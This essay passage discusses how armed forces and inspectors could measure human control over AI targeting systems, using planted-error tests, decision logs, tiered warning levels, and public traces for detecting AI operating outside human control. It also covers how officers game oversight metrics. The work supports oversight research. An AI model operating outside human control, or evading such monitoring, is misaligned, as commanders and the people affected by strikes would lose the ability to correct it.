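NATO researchers have divided human control into six parts that resemble the components of operator agency. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, list them in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* as freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. They stress that each is a matter of degree. They also want armed forces to give staff a way to report a loss of human control, which could alert commanders to problems between formal tests.

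NATO has not settled on a way to score these parts. A summary of a 2024 symposium by NATO's science and technology organisation (STO) calls for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. A further STO report, published in January 2026, found broad agreement that human control is necessary but different views of what it involves in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

The same month, Bode's team at the University of Southern Denmark published the AutoPractices Project's toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The team compiled its 54 practices with 49 specialists, and they cover a system's life from before development to retirement. The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, decide on suitable actions in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used.

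Several of the toolkit's practices would support the tests described here. It recommends logs of the targeting process, independent audits, and recorders like the "black boxes" on airliners, which could store what the people involved saw as well as technical data. It also recommends testing how well users understand a system. It warns that staff may treat ethical and legal checks as a list to tick off so that a product can be delivered. For riskier uses, it proposes stronger measures, such as slowing the system down or having several operators review each decision.

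The toolkit leaves the details to each armed force, so it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch or how many targets are too many. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes the project's surveys, interviews and workshops but no trial with operators. The practices are therefore informed advice, and how much they improve judgement is still unknown.

SYNTHComm, short for "synthesized command", would provide more of the raw data. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a continuous archive of the system's actions, the sequence of decisions and operators' inputs. An inspector could use it to calculate decision times and override rates, and perhaps to see whether an officer opened the original video before approving a target. But the inspector couldn't tell from the archive whether the officer understood the video.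 The performance measures listed in the paper, such as the precision of the system's inferences and its ability to recover from faults, mostly concern the machine.

Annett and Giordano (2026) present a table of five levels of autonomy as a practical tool for seeing where human judgement gets compressed. At the second level, the AI's choice of options starts to influence people before they deliberate. At the third, people think less deeply because the machine does more of the work. These are plausible hypotheses about where agency declines, and planted errors could test them, but Annett and Giordano report no trial.

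The article on The Cove proposes procedures that a single unit could try in its next exercise. A second person would have to authorise riskier AI-recommended strikes. A legal officer would ask whether the unit could show that the target was lawful using evidence "independent of the AI". After each strike, the unit would record which model produced the recommendation, the model's confidence and how people verified the recommendation. A headquarters could try these procedures with half its teams and compare how many planted errors each half caught.

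### Secret logs and clues from public records

Armies have good reasons to keep targeting logs secret, since an enemy could use them to learn what the software recognises and how to deceive it. They may also want to avoid embarrassment. As a compromise, cleared inspectors could examine the raw logs and publish only a few summary figures, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught at each workload. The inspectors would need to choose the units and dates themselves, because an army could otherwise limit them to its best headquarters on quiet days.

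Researchers without access have to look for indirect signs. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to use public information to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The paper identifies 12 kinds of trace, including users' published conversations with AI, unexpected network connections, and changes in an institution's purchases and budgets. It describes purchasing and budget records as easy to collect but only moderately informative.

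Bollinger and colleagues' work isn't specifically about armed forces, but such records could give a rough idea of how many targets each reviewer has to check. Suppose an army cuts its analysts by half and buys software that nominates ten times as many targets. If it uses all the nominations, each analyst has 20 times as many to check. The records wouldn't show whether the army uses them all or has added reviewers elsewhere. Network traffic would probably reveal less, because an army can run its software on a closed network. Bollinger and colleagues say that public sources can't be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and in June 2026 they had no confirmed case to test their methods on.

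They also describe a loss of control that can happen without the machine misbehaving. As an AI system proves useful, people check its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. They argue that detecting this requires monitoring how people respond to the system, which existing technical frameworks don't do. One could test this by planting errors and seeing whether people catch them, but outsiders can't do that without the army's cooperation.

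### Staged diligence and results on paper

Officers who know that an inspector is watching may slow down and open every file. Inspectors can check for this by comparing decision times during the visit with logs from the weeks before. If the typical review lasts four minutes during the visit but lasted 30 seconds before it, the visit shows what officers can do, while the older logs better reflect what they normally do. Planting errors throughout routine training would also help, because officers could not be sure which nominations were tests.

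Once a measurement becomes a target, people may meet it without doing what it was supposed to encourage. An officer can satisfy a 30-second minimum by waiting before pressing the button, or meet a quota of overrides by rejecting a few good targets. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that human oversight of military AI often meets the formal requirement but is undermined by incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability.

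Catch rates are harder to fake if organisers keep changing the errors and also count wrongly rejected targets. But a commander who punishes reviewers for every miss gives them a reason to share the answers. The AutoPractices toolkit similarly notes that documentation does little good if people are afraid to report problems. It would be better to use the results to change workloads, software and training, and to keep them out of individual officers' performance reviews.

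People may also agree on the test results but disagree about whether a unit has lost its agency. Suppose one unit catches 90% of planted errors but can't stop a weapon after launch, while another can stop almost any attack but catches only 20% of the errors. The first has more informed judgement, and the second is better able to intervene. Averaging the two measures would hide this difference, and the weights would reflect a moral choice more than a scientific finding. Inspectors should report each component separately, and an army should decide before a test which losses of judgement or ability to intervene would make it change its practice. Otherwise it can emphasise whichever component it did best on.

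### One limit or several warning levels

The simplest way to act on these tests is to set a fixed passing score. An army could require reviewers to catch at least 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90%, before they may approve real targets. Such a rule is easy to understand, and an inspector can easily check compliance.

But a single test is a poor way to enforce a precise limit. A unit whose true catch rate is exactly 90% would, by chance, catch fewer than 54 errors about 39% of the time. A unit that fell from 60 to 55 within a year would still pass, although the drop could be an early sign of fading skill.

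Several warning levels would make chance results less costly and allow an army to respond earlier. For example:

| Errors caught out of 60 | Response |
|---|---|
| 54 or more | Test again at the usual time |
| 42 to 53 | Test again within a month and look for the cause |
| 41 or fewer | Limit the number of nominations until the unit improves |

A good unit that has an unlucky day would only have to repeat the test. A fall of ten or more since the last test could also trigger a review, whatever the score. The army could cap unit B's nominations at 60 an hour, or somewhat lower to leave a margin before the point where performance drops sharply. Unit A has no obvious place for a cap, so its commander would have to decide how many missed errors are acceptable.

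The warning levels are still cut-offs, and they give a commander more to argue about. A review can also end with a recommendation that nobody follows. The army should therefore fix the response to each level in advance and have someone outside the unit's chain of command enforce it.

Fixed limits make more sense for conditions that don't need a statistical estimate. An army could forbid officers to approve a target when they can see only the software's recommendation, however well the unit did in its last exercise. It could also refuse to count a veto as a safeguard if a person couldn't realistically use it before the weapon strikes.
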